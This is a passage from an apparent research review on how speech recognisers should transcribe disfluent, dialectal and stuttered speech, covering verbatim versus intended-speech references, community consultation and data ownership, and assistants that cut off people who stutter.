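Such variations can affect conclusions about a whole test set. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026) compared error rates on its Hindi recordings with those on another Hindi benchmark, Lahaja. Vaani had appeared more difficult, but the gap shrank or reversed under the scoring method that accepted the most variation. Some of the apparent recognition errors were legitimate variations in how people write Hindi.

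A smaller reform would be for researchers to say which convention they used. According to *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, very few papers on recognising atypical speech do so clearly. Choi and colleagues recommend starting there, since it only requires writing "15% (clean reference)" instead of "15%". Benchmark makers could then produce several references for 10% to 20% of their data and pay for more only if the scores differ widely.

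### Transcription style in African American English

Transcribers differ on more than disfluency. Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, collected six transcripts of the same ten hours of African American English (AAE). Linguists had made one for the CORAAL archive. Rev's transcribers made two, one of them after the researchers had tagged the speakers' accent as African American, and the transcription company Amberscript made another. Rev's recogniser and Whisper produced the last two.

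When the researchers scored the human transcripts against one another, treating one as the machine's output, the error rates ranged from about 10% to 20%. The two recognisers' error rates could change by about 5 percentage points depending on which human transcript served as the reference. A recogniser with a 12% error rate on this kind of speech may therefore differ from its reference no more than a second professional transcriber would.

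Heuser and colleagues tested three explanations for the differences between transcripts. Choices about how verbatim to be, such as whether to drop a filler, accounted for the most. Grammar came second, as when one transcript keeps a feature of AAE and another replaces it with the mainstream form. Spelling differences, such as "gonna" versus "going to", accounted for very little. Together, the three explained just under 30% of the differences, and some of the rest must be due to mishearing.

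The study by Heuser and colleagues shows that a reference transcript for AAE depends heavily on who writes it, even when the customer has asked for a verbatim transcript. Choi and colleagues cite the study as evidence that transcription style drives much of the measured disparity for AAE speakers, but it can't show that, because Heuser and colleagues had no recordings of any other group for comparison.

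Rev's style guide told transcribers to use "English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". Those two instructions conflict for a sentence like "he a pastor". Heuser and colleagues suggest clarifying the guide or letting the customer choose whether a transcript keeps the dialect's grammar. That choice should be separate from whether to remove disfluencies, because a speaker may want every "um" removed and the grammar left alone.

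### Recognisers with a style setting

User choice requires a recogniser that can reliably produce more than one style. Whisper's training data mixed verbatim and tidied transcripts without labelling them, so the model keeps some hesitations and drops others. In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) reproduced the problem by training models on different mixtures. The output was inconsistent when between 15% and 85% of the training transcripts were verbatim.

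They solved this by training the model on both a verbatim and an intended-speech transcript of the same recording, with a marker to tell it which one to produce. They first left Whisper unchanged and trained only the new markers. On a test of German disfluencies, its F1 score, which combines the share of disfluencies found with the share of detections that are correct, rose from 10% to 79%. They then trained part of the model too, using verbatim examples in English only, and the German score reached 94%. Whisper had evidently already learned much of the ability to transcribe disfluencies, but users had no way to ask for it.

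Rev already offered a style setting for English (Bhandari et al., 2024), and the markers extend the idea to a second language. However, the high score for German comes from 202 sentences that speakers recorded with planned disfluencies, so it may not carry over to people who stutter. In English, the new system was good at repetitions but scored only 43% on broken-off words, such as "li-" before "like", partly because it often wrote them in a different form from the reference. For the disfluent recordings in the training data, GPT-4o produced the intended-speech transcripts by editing the verbatim ones, so "intended" there means a language model's reconstruction of what the speaker meant.

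Wagner and colleagues also separated style from content in Whisper's errors. They measured the share of words in the intended-speech reference that were missing from the output and attributed the rest of the WER to style. On AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, style made up about 60% of the reported WER. That figure is probably too high, since words the recogniser invented would also count as style. Testers could use the measure, together with a check for invented text, to compare the content of transcripts in different styles.

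### SpeechSpectrum

Several people who made the argument about reference monism also designed an interface for choosing a style. *SpeechSpectrum* (2026) describes eight levels, from a record that includes every sigh to a few keywords. An invented sentence shows how they differ.

| Level | Possible output |
|---|---|
| Paralinguistic | [sighs] I, I um think we're gonna miss the deadline |
| Verbatim | I, I um think we're gonna miss the deadline |
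| Selected disfluencies | I, I think we're gonna miss the deadline |
| Non-verbatim | I think we're gonna miss the deadline |
| Standardised | I think we are going to miss the deadline |
| Enhanced | I think that we will not meet the deadline. |
| Bullet points | • Team will probably miss deadline |
| Keywords | deadline, delay |

To find out whether people would want different levels, the researchers recruited 52 people through academic and professional networks. They saw four of the levels (verbatim, non-verbatim, enhanced and bullet points) and chose the most useful for each of six tasks. They imagined being a judge with a deposition, a doctor with a nurse's dictated notes, or a team leader with a meeting transcript.

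Their choices depended more on the task than on the profession. To judge whether a defendant seemed confident, participants most often chose the verbatim transcript, but they preferred bullet points for the events before the crash. For the action items from a meeting, bullet points led the next choice by 65 percentage points. The four versions were about equally popular when participants had to work out exactly how long a patient's chest pain had lasted. One participant with medical expertise didn't want to "dig through a verbatim dialogue" for quick information.

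The researchers say that control over the transcript improves support for such tasks. They measured which version people thought would help, but didn't check whether participants answered the questions more accurately or compare them with people who had no choice. The finding that preferences vary by task is better supported, although a convenience sample of 52 can't show how common each preference is.

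The researchers also tested whether a language model could predict these choices and so set the style automatically. They had GPT-5.1 answer the six questions three times as each of 52 personas, which matched the participants' professional backgrounds. The model's most common answer matched the participants' in three of the six tasks. Its answers also varied far less than theirs. It chose bullet points every time for the patient's symptoms and the meeting's action items. The LLM judges in Samiksha had similarly varied less than human raters.

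The personas specified only whether the person worked in speech recognition, whether they worked in science or technology, and whether they had legal or medical expertise. That is too little to predict an individual's taste, so the test may understate how well a newer model could predict it from a record of someone's past choices. The test is still good evidence against designing a default for users invented from job descriptions.

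The participants were also reading other people's words, and speakers may judge differently when the words are their own. In *Desirable Unfamiliarity* (2025), a study of dictation software, thirteen participants praised a version that turned their speech into formal written text, but that version also risked misinterpreting them. One participant complained that text that kept changing on screen "stopped me from talking".

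### The majority default and the limits of settings

Suppose 100 people use a speech recogniser, and 80 want clean text while 20 want a verbatim transcript. If the developer gives everybody the style that wins a vote, the system fails 20 of them. Consulting more people wouldn't help, because the vote already reflects what users want. A setting that defaults to clean text but lets users switch to verbatim can serve all 100.

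It does so only if the 20 switch. If one in ten of them finds and changes the setting, the system still fails 18. If the developer had made verbatim the default and one in ten of the dissatisfied users switched, it would fail 72. The default therefore still matters a great deal, and a survey or vote is a sensible way to choose it. Developers could reduce the remaining failures by showing new users two sample transcripts and asking which they prefer.

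Mei and colleagues suspect that default settings determine which style most users get, but they give no usage figures. Neither *SpeechSpectrum* nor Wagner and colleagues measured how many people would change a style setting in everyday use. *SpeechSpectrum* recommends adjustable defaults suited to the task, which would take users less effort than choosing among eight levels each time.

Many users never see the setting. Bhandari and colleagues describe Rev's choice between verbatim and non-verbatim output as part of its developer tools. An employer that buys transcripts of video interviews could choose the style for every applicant, and the applicants might not know there was another. In other cases, a regulator has already chosen for both speaker and viewer. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) notes that the US Federal Communications Commission requires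 verbatim captions for material captioned in advance.

Speakers and readers can also want opposite things from the same transcript. The participants who chose the verbatim deposition wanted to judge the defendant's confidence, and one said that repetition and stuttering help reveal how certain someone is. That inference could be badly wrong for a defendant who stutters or has aphasia, who would have good reason to want clean text even though the court would have good reason to want the exact words.

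Software can produce both a clean and a verbatim transcript from one recording, which works well when the speaker is happy for each reader to have the version they need. A patient might send clean messages to friends and let a therapist see every repetition. But if any reader can switch to the verbatim version, choosing clean text doesn't protect the speaker. A developer who gives both speakers and readers a setting also has to decide whose setting takes priority, and that decision will often fall to the organisation that pays for the transcripts.

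## The case that consultation without power changes little

An organisation that pays for transcripts can overrule the style a speaker has chosen. Researchers and developers have similar freedom after a survey or workshop, because they decide what to do about what people want. Sceptics of participation think this makes most consultation nearly worthless. Their best-known text is about American cities in the 1960s.

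Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power each gives people over the result. She had worked on the subject at the US housing department, and many of her examples come from Model Cities, a federal programme that paid city governments to plan the renewal of poor neighbourhoods. The right-hand column below applies her scheme to speech recognition.

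| Rung | What happens | A speech-recognition equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use a residents' committee to advertise their plan | A company puts a support group's logo on a finished product |
| 2. Therapy | Officials try to cure the participants | A company coaches people who stutter to speak more fluently to its assistant |
| 3. Informing | Officials announce decisions | A company announces that its transcripts omit repetitions |
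| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions | A company surveys users about transcript styles |
| 5. Placation | Residents advise, officials decide | A company can overrule its user advisory board |
| 6. Partnership | Residents and officials negotiate | A company and a user group must agree on the default |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold a majority or a veto | A user group can block a release |
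| 8. Citizen control | Residents run the programme | A community builds and runs its own recogniser |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder of citizen participation "nonparticipation", the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. Most of the AI projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed were one-off consultations and would probably sit on the fourth rung, which counts as tokenism.

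Some of Arnstein's sharpest criticism was of surveys. "Nothing ever happens with those damned questions," one woman complained. Survey after survey had found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing what else they could have. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. The aphasia survey by Mei and colleagues had a milder form of this problem because it used a fixed list of options.

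Residents in Philadelphia got further up Arnstein's ladder of participation. The city had written an application of more than 400 pages for Model Cities money and asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. The leaders threatened a protest, won a couple of weeks to review the document and rewrote the section on participation, which the city then submitted word for word. Their organisation gained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for staff and expenses, and the right to delay plans until it and the city had settled their differences. By Arnstein's count, about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to any significant degree, and all but one of those did so because residents forced them to.

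Arnstein admitted that her ladder was crude. She treated residents and officials as two blocs, although each group had many internal disagreements, and she thought a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs. The ladder also does not show whether a right is binding. The Norwegian metalworkers' agreement of 1975 gave employees only a right to early information, which puts it on the third rung. But managers could not withdraw that right when it became inconvenient, so it was probably worth more than a seat on many advisory boards.

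### Unpaid work and borrowed legitimacy

In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) applied this criticism to AI and warned of "participation washing". They point out that people already participate in machine learning on a vast scale, mostly without being asked. Hundreds of thousands of people took the photographs in ImageNet, which developers used to train image recognition, and online pieceworkers labelled the photographs. Web users label more pictures when they prove that they are human. Sloane and colleagues consider this to be work, and want companies to ask for consent, let people opt out and pay those who agree.

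By that standard, the people in Liang and Wassink's study who adapt their speech to voice assistants are working too. If a company then invites them to a workshop to explain what went wrong, they work on the same fault a second time.

Sloane and colleagues' most useful argument is that a company may pay for consultation while designing a product, but it makes its money by selling that product in many more places without a matching rise in costs. Consulting people again in each new place would raise those costs. A transcript style that suits a weekly aphasia group in Boston could therefore become the default for people with aphasia in Glasgow or Lagos, and the company could still describe it as community-approved.

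Consultation can also make a decision look more legitimate than it is. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme example of British colonial governments in tropical Africa, which ruled through local chiefs in the 1920s. This let them claim that Africans took part in government while the chiefs enforced colonial rules. Six of the seven people who wrote the paper worked at Google or DeepMind, so the warning comes partly from inside the industry. Birhane and colleagues also argue that participatory exercises run by private companies cannot replace democratic decisions on matters of major public concern. A company's user panel would be a poor body to decide, for instance, whether the police may use automatic transcripts as evidence.

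Neither paper measures how often companies consult people merely to justify decisions they have already made. Sloane and colleagues propose a database of failed participation projects, which would help designers avoid past mistakes but could not show how common failure is unless somebody also recorded the successes.

A further objection is that consultation usually starts after somebody else has chosen the problem. In *Must NLP be Extractive?* (2024), Steven Bird, a linguist at Charles Darwin University in Australia, makes this point about whole languages. He counts about 500 of the world's 7,000 languages as institutional. The other 6,500 are spoken vernaculars, whose speakers use a contact language with outsiders. Bird argues that speech recognition and machine translation should serve the contact languages and that technologists should approach the vernaculars differently.

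If Bird is right, a workshop on how to spell a vernacular in transcripts could go perfectly and still waste the speakers' time. In the Indigenous community Bird describes, local people took a project that would have extracted material from them and reshaped it to fit their own emphasis on relationships. But a rule for 6,500 languages also means that an outsider chooses the problem. Some of these communities may want a speech recogniser, and they should be able to say so.

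### Who chose the question, and who can say no

In four language technology projects, communities had more than a consultative role. StammerTalk, an online community of Chinese-speaking people who stutter, recorded its own speech dataset. Li and Wu (2024) followed that process from the start in *I Want to Publicize My Stutter*. In the United States, Howard University, a historically Black university, worked with Google to collect 600 hours of African American English speech. Birhane and colleagues describe the other two: Masakhane, a network of volunteers who work on African languages, and Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that organised recordings of the Māori language.

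| Project | Who chose the question | Who controls the data | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| StammerTalk | Its volunteer leaders, in conversation with a researcher | The leaders | The leaders, until they release the recordings |
| Howard and Google | Researchers at both institutions | Howard owns and licenses it; Google may use it | Howard, to other applicants |
| Masakhane | Participants, who voted on meeting agendas | Participants make it and share it openly | Participants, but only inside the project |
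| Te Hiku | The Māori community | The Māori community | The Māori community |

StammerTalk's dataset is close to citizen control. *Towards Fair and Inclusive Speech Recognition for Stuttering* (Li and Wu, 2024) reports that it contains about 50 hours of Mandarin from 72 speakers. Two volunteers who stutter, Rong and Lezhi, interviewed 70 others and had each read out 200 voice commands. They accepted anyone who identified as a person who stutters, without a medical assessment. Rong also insisted on verbatim transcripts to keep the stutters in the record. People who stutter may or may not want such transcripts in daily use.

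The leaders had authority but very little money. Both had full-time jobs and gave up evenings and weekends. Rong paid participants about $14 each, partly out of his own pocket. A Chinese data company labelled the recordings for free, but its annotators did not stutter and needed three rounds of training. Rong still found parts of their work unsatisfactory afterwards. Arnstein had noted, among the arguments against community control, that residents may win control of a programme without enough money to make it succeed.

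Community control did not remove every conflict between the project and its participants. People relaxed when they talked to someone else who stuttered, so they stuttered less, which made the recordings less representative. The interviewers encouraged some participants to stutter on purpose, and Lezhi sometimes asked uncomfortable questions to recreate the tension of a job interview. Of 49 participants who answered a question about difficulties, 17 said stuttering deliberately had been hard. A technology company that did the same would probably face complaints. Still, 52 of 55 participants called the session satisfying or very satisfying. Rong had personally invited them to take the survey, which may have discouraged criticism, but the result is too lopsided for politeness alone to explain.

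Ownership is the weakest part of the arrangement. StammerTalk has no legal status in any country, so it would struggle to enforce a licence. Participants agreed to non-commercial use, but the two leaders disagreed about what to release. Rong wanted to release the recordings under a non-commercial licence, while Lezhi, worried about privacy and the law, wanted to release only analyses and models. The people who stutter had won the right to decide, so they had to settle this disagreement themselves.

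Howard University has the legal standing that StammerTalk lacks. It owns the recordings, which come from 32 states, and controls their licensing. At first it gave access only to researchers at historically Black colleges and universities, and said it would consider others later. According to Howard's *A Tool for All*, the team paid participants, sent them newsletters and wrote guidelines for any institution that uses the data.

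However, Howard University owns the recordings, not the people who were recorded. Google may use the recordings to improve its own products, and Howard's announcement mentions no way to withdraw that permission. On the ladder, this looks like a partnership between Howard and Google, with the speakers somewhere lower. Lucretia Williams, who led the project for Howard, has written that she constantly asks herself, "Are we going about this the right way?" She fears what powerful institutions might do with Black people's data, but she also fears that technology will exclude Black people if they withhold it.

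Masakhane and Te Hiku resolved that dilemma in opposite ways. More than 400 people from over 20 countries joined Masakhane's translation work, which had no entry requirements or fixed roles. They produced 46 benchmarks for translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. Birhane and colleagues worry that companies with more computing power could turn such shared resources into products and keep the profits, though they don't name a company that has done so.

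In ten days in 2018, Māori speakers recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech for Te Hiku, enough to build a speech recogniser. Companies wanted access to the data, but the community refused, arguing that outsiders with no connection to the language would shape its future. It insisted that any technology built with the recordings must benefit Māori people first, and that Māori people should build it.

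A community that restricts access to its speech data also makes it harder for independent critics to show that commercial recognisers fail its members. The sceptics tend to overlook this drawback. The 2020 audit of racial gaps, for example, relied on recordings of African American speakers that linguists had made available. Te Hiku could reduce the problem by testing commercial products itself and publishing only the scores.

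### What people who stutter want from a data owner

Few studies have asked contributors how they want their recordings governed. For *Govern With, Not For* (2025), Li, Liu and colleagues interviewed eight organisers and researchers in the stuttering community and surveyed 149 people who stutter, 83 in China and 66 in the United States. Respondents in both countries were more willing to share recordings with universities and stuttering charities than with companies or the media, with government agencies in between.

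Payment mattered least of the four considerations in the survey. On a five-point scale of importance, it averaged 3.4 in China and 2.7 in the United States, while knowing who had access to the data averaged 4.3 in both. Most StammerTalk participants also took part to support the community, and 29 of 55 put money among their least important reasons. This weakens the complaint about unpaid labour a little, at least for projects that people see as their own. It doesn't mean a company should get the same labour cheaply. Both groups of respondents also came through stuttering organisations, whose members are probably more willing than most people to volunteer.

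Chinese and American respondents differed considerably on commercial use, although Li and colleagues emphasise how similar the two countries' answers were. Chinese respondents rated the acceptability of using their speech to develop commercial products at 4.3 on average, and American respondents rated it at 3.2. The Chinese respondents were nevertheless reluctant to give recordings directly to companies. They might accept a community body that held the recordings and licensed them for particular products, though many of the Americans would still object.

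The interviews show how hard it is for such a body to do its job. The organisers of the Library of Disfluent Voices, an open collection of recordings by people who stutter, were short of time and took most of their consent form from ChatGPT. One of them realised only later that a technology company might want the recordings for something else. Two people who had collected Chinese stuttered speech spent nearly a year on the rules for sharing it across borders. Respondents also wanted regular updates and an easy way to delete their data, which somebody has to provide for as long as the dataset exists. Deletion is only a partial remedy, because removing a recording from an archive does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

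### Refusal as a result

People who are consulted can say no. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, counts heeding people's refusal as a form of participation, alongside asking for their views, and Birhane and colleagues treat Te Hiku's decision the same way. Refusals can also be narrow. One academic who helps run a database of disfluent speech told Li and colleagues that she had turned down an artist who wanted the recordings for an installation, because the speakers had not given them for that purpose. She later deleted the recordings of a contributor who had changed their mind years after taking part.

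*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, from August 2026, extends the idea of refusal from data to the recogniser. It uses the term "productive non-recognition" for cases in which a community would prefer that a system not recognise or record certain speech, whether to follow cultural protocol, protect privacy or resist surveillance. The paper notes that communities with a history of state or corporate monitoring may reject a speech system even when it works accurately, and calls this a rational response to risk. It proposes that communities help decide whether to deploy a system at all.

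Ordinary scoring penalises a system that respects a community's wish to keep certain speech off the record. Suppose an elder says ten words of a prayer that the community does not want transcribed, and the recogniser correctly writes nothing. Against a normal reference transcript, that counts as ten deletions in ten words, a word error rate of 100%. Testers would need to mark the passage as one that should produce no text, and count every transcribed word as an error.

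Building the system is harder than scoring it. To stay silent during a prayer, a recogniser has to detect that somebody is praying, and developers would normally train it to do so on recordings of prayers, which the community wants to withhold. A switch that turns off the microphone would avoid this problem if the people in the room controlled it. A switch would not prevent surveillance, because an agency that wants to listen would leave the microphone on. In that case, only a decision not to deploy the system, backed by law or contract, would protect people.

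A right to refuse also raises the question of who may refuse on behalf of whom. A community's elders might oppose any speech recogniser for their language while a younger member with a hand injury wants to dictate messages in it. A veto by the elders would protect the community against outsiders but leave that person without the tool. Refusal is easiest to justify when it covers particular material, such as ceremonies or recordings that the community made together, and hardest when it prevents individuals from using their own speech as they like.

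### Has consultation changed a product?

One reply to the sceptics is that consultation sometimes works, and Arnstein gives an example. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed lessons in how to shop because local shopkeepers were overcharging them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to help create credit institutions in the neighbourhood. The residents had no veto, but the planners were willing to listen and learned something they hadn't known.

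Modest consultation has had similar effects on speech research. It set the cleaning rules in the aphasia audit and helped set the weights in Kafle and Huenerfauth's caption score. Li and Wu prepared two sets of reference transcripts for StammerTalk's recordings before scoring Whisper and another recogniser on them. One kept the stutters, and the other removed repeated words and interjections. These changes to datasets and metrics disprove the sceptics' strongest claim, that participation without a transfer of power achieves nothing.

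But all of these changes took place in research, where the people who ran the consultation could also carry out the result. Users of a commercial recogniser benefit only if a company changes the product. None of these studies documents a company that changed its recogniser's default output because the people being transcribed had asked for the change. The aphasia audit was unlikely to find such a case, because several companies would have had little to change to meet its respondents' wishes.

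The lack of documented cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies seldom explain why they change a default, and some may have responded to users without publishing anything. Researchers have also paid the question little attention. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* reviewed 44 papers on speech recognition and AAE or similar varieties. Of these, 31 came from machine learning and language processing, 11 from research on how people use computers, and two from linguistics. The review found many technical remedies but a serious shortage of work on community control and accountability.

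A convincing case would need a dated record of what people asked for, the product's default before and after, and some reason to think the company would not have made the change anyway. Google's work with Howard is a good candidate. Testers could run the same AAE recordings through Google's recogniser before and after the company trained it on the new data. A lower error rate would show that the new data had helped, but not that the speakers had gained any say over the output, such as whether the recogniser keeps their grammar, unless Google had also asked them about that and acted on the answer.

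Communities may have more influence if they bargain before handing over recordings of their speech. Philadelphia's residents had leverage because the city wanted its application to go through without a public fight. A company that needs recordings of stuttering or AAE is in a position somewhat like the city's, but only until it has them. The owner of a dataset could license it for a year at a time and make renewal depend on published error rates for the speakers' group, or on a style setting that those speakers helped to choose. The company could still look for recordings elsewhere, so such terms would work best where good recordings are scarce.

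## Whether people who stutter and their therapists want the same transcript

A group that gains a say in how a speech recogniser transcribes its members still has to agree on what to ask for. Researchers have found that people who stutter mostly prefer intended-speech transcripts for everyday use, while speech-language pathologists, the therapists who treat stuttering, prefer verbatim ones for clinical work. But some of the strongest advocates of verbatim transcripts stutter themselves, so people who stutter also disagree with each other.

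About 1% of people stutter. Researchers call the interruptions in their speech stuttering events. In a repetition, the speaker says a sound, syllable or word several times, as in "p-p-pop". In a prolongation, they stretch a sound, as in "mmmmmom". In a block, they get stuck and fall silent or make a strained noise such as a gasp. Many people who stutter also use fillers such as "um" to get past a block.

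A verbatim transcript can show repetitions, but ordinary spelling has no good way to show a silent block. For *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, a study at Apple, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected voice commands and dictated messages from 41 people with moderate or severe stutters. About 39% of the recordings contained a block and 36% a prolongation, so even a verbatim transcript would leave out much of how these people stutter.

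### What each group asked for

In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, Hawau Olamide Toyin and colleagues compared the two groups directly by surveying 40 people who stutter and 30 therapists. Most therapists rated verbatim transcripts as highly useful and intended-speech transcripts more neutrally. They need the repetitions to assess how severe a stutter is, document it and plan treatment. People who stutter tended to favor intended-speech transcripts. The paper gives no average ratings for either kind of transcript, so the size of the difference is unknown, as is the number of people who disagreed with their own group.

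The two questionnaires also covered different uses. People who stutter rated how useful each tool would be in their daily lives, and therapists rated how useful it would be in clinical work. The apparent disagreement between the groups may therefore reflect a difference between the uses. For example, a therapist dictating a shopping list presumably doesn't want every "um" transcribed either. Asking both groups about both uses would settle the matter with little extra work.

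Other answers in the survey suggest that the kind of transcript people want depends heavily on its use. Among respondents with a clear opinion, about 65% of people who stutter and 80% of therapists preferred software that marks when and where someone stutters to software that only detects whether they do. One person who stutters wanted an app that "shows the moments or words where I stumble the most". Such an app has to record the stutters that an intended-speech transcript removes.

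Toyin and colleagues also reviewed 228 papers on technology for stuttered speech. About 59% of those on speech recognition aimed to transcribe intended speech, and most of the rest aimed for verbatim transcripts. The reviewers often had to infer the aim from the dataset or the cleaning rules, and in about 7% of cases they couldn't tell. Fewer than 20% of all the papers reported any collaboration with therapists or people who stutter, and most of that was help with collecting or labelling data. Only seven involved either group in evaluation.

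Many researchers are thus giving people who stutter roughly the transcript they prefer, without asking them. The other tools match their preferences less often. Of the 228 papers, 170 dealt with identifying stuttering, and 72 had "detection" in the title, but only six of those 72 located the events in time, as both groups wanted. The others sorted short, pre-cut clips into categories.

### The argument for keeping the stutter

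Sridhar and Wu (2025), who both stutter, argue in *J-j-j-just Stutter* for verbatim transcripts, which they say give people agency over how others see their speech. Sridhar transcribed 2,621 three-second podcast clips in both verbatim and non-verbatim styles, and the two researchers scored two versions of Whisper against each set.

| Speech and reference | Whisper large-v2 | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
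| Stuttered, verbatim | 43.5% | 41.4% |
| Stuttered, intended speech | 48.9% | 42.0% |
| Fluent | 23.4% | 23.0% |

The newer version improved by about 7 percentage points against the intended-speech reference but by only 2 against the verbatim one. It also became worse at keeping repeated words. The older version transcribed one clip as "So, j-j-j-j-j-just", and the newer one transcribed it as "so just". Somebody dictating a text message would probably welcome the loss of repeated words, but Sridhar and Wu consider it a step backwards because it makes it harder for people who stutter to preserve their speech as it was.

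However, speakers have agency only if they can choose how their speech is transcribed. A recogniser that always wrote "j-j-j-just" would give them no more control than one that always wrote "just". The argument therefore supports offering verbatim transcripts, for instance through the style markers that Wagner and colleagues trained, more strongly than it supports making them the default. The researchers drew on their own experience and earlier community work and did not survey anyone, so their argument can show why some people want their stutter transcribed, but not how many do.

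The same person could sensibly want verbatim transcripts in a research archive and clean ones on their phone. *AS-70* (Gong, Xue and colleagues, 2024) presents StammerTalk's Mandarin recordings with verbatim transcripts, so researchers can use them both for speech recognition and for detecting stuttering events. Transcribing the repetitions lets a dataset maker delete them later, whereas ones that nobody wrote down can't be restored.

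Some output is wrong by either standard. Whisper sometimes transcribed stuttered sounds as invented noises such as "oink oink oink", which Sridhar and Wu describe as degrading. The newer version invented text in 2.9% of stuttered clips, down from 14%, and in 0.9% of fluent ones.

### Fluent speech in real time

Some people who stutter want software to change the sound of their speech as well as the transcript. In *STEAMROLLER*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people from stuttering support communities before building a system that replaces stuttered speech with fluent speech. Two-thirds said stuttering made them harder to understand, especially at work, and two-thirds stressed the need for instant correction in formal settings such as presentations, phone calls and interviews. A third wanted to compare the repaired version with the original.

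The interviews covered what participants expected of a repair system, so they were a poor way to find out whether people wanted repair at all. People who object to the idea may not have volunteered. The answers do show that some people want repair, and the participants came from the same kind of support community as some advocates of verbatim transcripts.

The resulting system first transcribes the speech with Whisper. Three copies of a language model then propose corrections, a fourth judges them, and a program reads the result aloud in a cloned version of the speaker's voice. In a test with 23 people who stutter, satisfaction with the repaired text averaged 4.3 out of 5, but seven participants said the voice lacked warmth and didn't fully sound like the speaker.

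Repairing a passage of 50 to 100 words took 3.8 seconds on average. Most participants accepted this delay for longer speech, but two thought it could disrupt spontaneous conversation. On a phone call, the other person might take the silence as a cue to speak. A person can also check a dictated message before sending it, but if live repair software gets their words wrong in a job interview, the employer hears the mistake in what sounds like the applicant's own voice.

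### Purpose, setting or identity

Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, give the best evidence on why preferences differ, though from only four people who stutter. They showed the participants transcripts of their own speech and asked about five uses: video-call captions, voice commands, dictated messages, therapy and teaching others about stuttering. Preferences varied with the use and the audience. Participants cared most about getting the content across when they used smart speakers or dictation, and with relatives and friends who already knew how they spoke. They valued verbatim transcripts more with people unfamiliar with stuttering, because these could convey the speaker's identity and raise awareness.

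These preferences can differ even within the same setting. The people interviewed for STEAMROLLER said they needed instant repair in interviews. Tatianna, a small-business owner in the study by Tang and colleagues, recalled a job interview in which her stutter was taken for a lack of competence. She wished there had been an accurate record of it to use as evidence. An applicant might reasonably want both fluent speech during the interview, to avoid prejudice, and a verbatim record afterwards, to prove any that occurred.

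A transcript's purpose doesn't fully explain what people want from it either. A verbatim transcript seems the obvious choice for therapy, and Amina wanted her therapist to see her "whole self". Adedotun and Benji cared less about labels for particular kinds of stutter, because they wanted therapy to help them accept their stuttering. Adedotun added that the labels might matter to someone working on fluency, since different kinds of stutter call for different techniques.

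This difference reflects a wider debate about what stuttering is. Christopher Constantino, a speech-language pathologist who stutters, has written, "Our pauses, hesitations, and silences carry semantic weight; they are meaningful and purposeful." *Cripping AI* (2026), which quotes him, also points out that a speaker can sound fluent by replacing every word they would block on. That complicates the idea of an intended-speech transcript. Someone who feels a block coming on "Tuesday" might say "the day after Monday" instead, so the words they spoke fluently are not the ones they first intended.

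Of the three explanations, purpose fits the most evidence, including the gap between therapists and people who stutter. Attitudes to stuttering seem to account for some of what remains, but a sample of four is too small to show how much. Researchers could ask a larger group to choose transcripts for several tasks and measure how each person feels about their stutter. Developers should set a default for each task if most people switch styles between tasks, but a single personal setting would be better if most people keep to one style.

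### Being cut off

People who stutter also report that voice assistants often stop listening before the speaker has finished, a problem that has little to do with transcript style. In the survey by Lea and colleagues, 25 of 61 people who stutter said that assistants cut them off often or always. Of the 59 who knew the technology well enough to answer, 36 said this kept them from using it more. One respondent wrote that a smart speaker "creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse". In 2026 Toyin and colleagues heard the same complaint and named it "Impatient ASR".

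The component responsible is the endpointer, a model that estimates, for each moment of audio, how likely it is that the user has finished speaking. The estimate is based on silence and may also take into account whether the last word sounds like the end of a request. Once it passes a threshold, the assistant stops listening. Because a block can look exactly like the end of a command, the assistant may stop listening while the user is still trying to speak.

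Word error rate (WER) usually doesn't reflect this failure, because testers give the recogniser a complete recording and bypass the endpointer. Even when testers include the endpointer, WER understates the harm. If the endpointer cuts off "set a timer for ten minutes" after "for", the user gets no timer, but WER is only 33% because two of the six words are missing.

Apple had set its threshold so that the endpointer cut off 3% of commands from the general population. On recordings from the 41 people with moderate or severe stutters, it cut off 23.8% of commands, and for seven of those people it cut off more than half. People who blocked more often were cut off more often. The researchers then used recordings from 50 other people who stutter to calculate three higher thresholds, each intended to lower the rate to 3% for a given severity of stutter.

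| Threshold set for | Recordings cut off | Median wait after the user finishes |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| Mild stuttering | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
| Moderate stuttering | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
| Severe stuttering | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

The fix required no new speech model, but every user with a higher threshold waits longer for an answer. A person who often blocks may gladly accept a two-second wait that may irritate someone who rarely does. Lea and colleagues suggested letting users choose among a few thresholds. Some phones already let users hold down a button while they speak, so the user alone decides when they have finished. All 27 respondents who had this feature called it useful, but it doesn't help someone talking to a smart speaker across the room.

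*Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection* (2026) also credits the new thresholds with cutting Apple's WER from 25.4% to 9.9%. That improvement came from two other changes. The researchers made the recogniser rely more on likely word sequences and less on doubtful sounds, which halved the WER, and then deleted fillers and repeated words from its output. They scored the result against an intended-speech reference, which favours such deletions. Annotators had guessed what each person meant to say, and the speakers hadn't confirmed the guesses.

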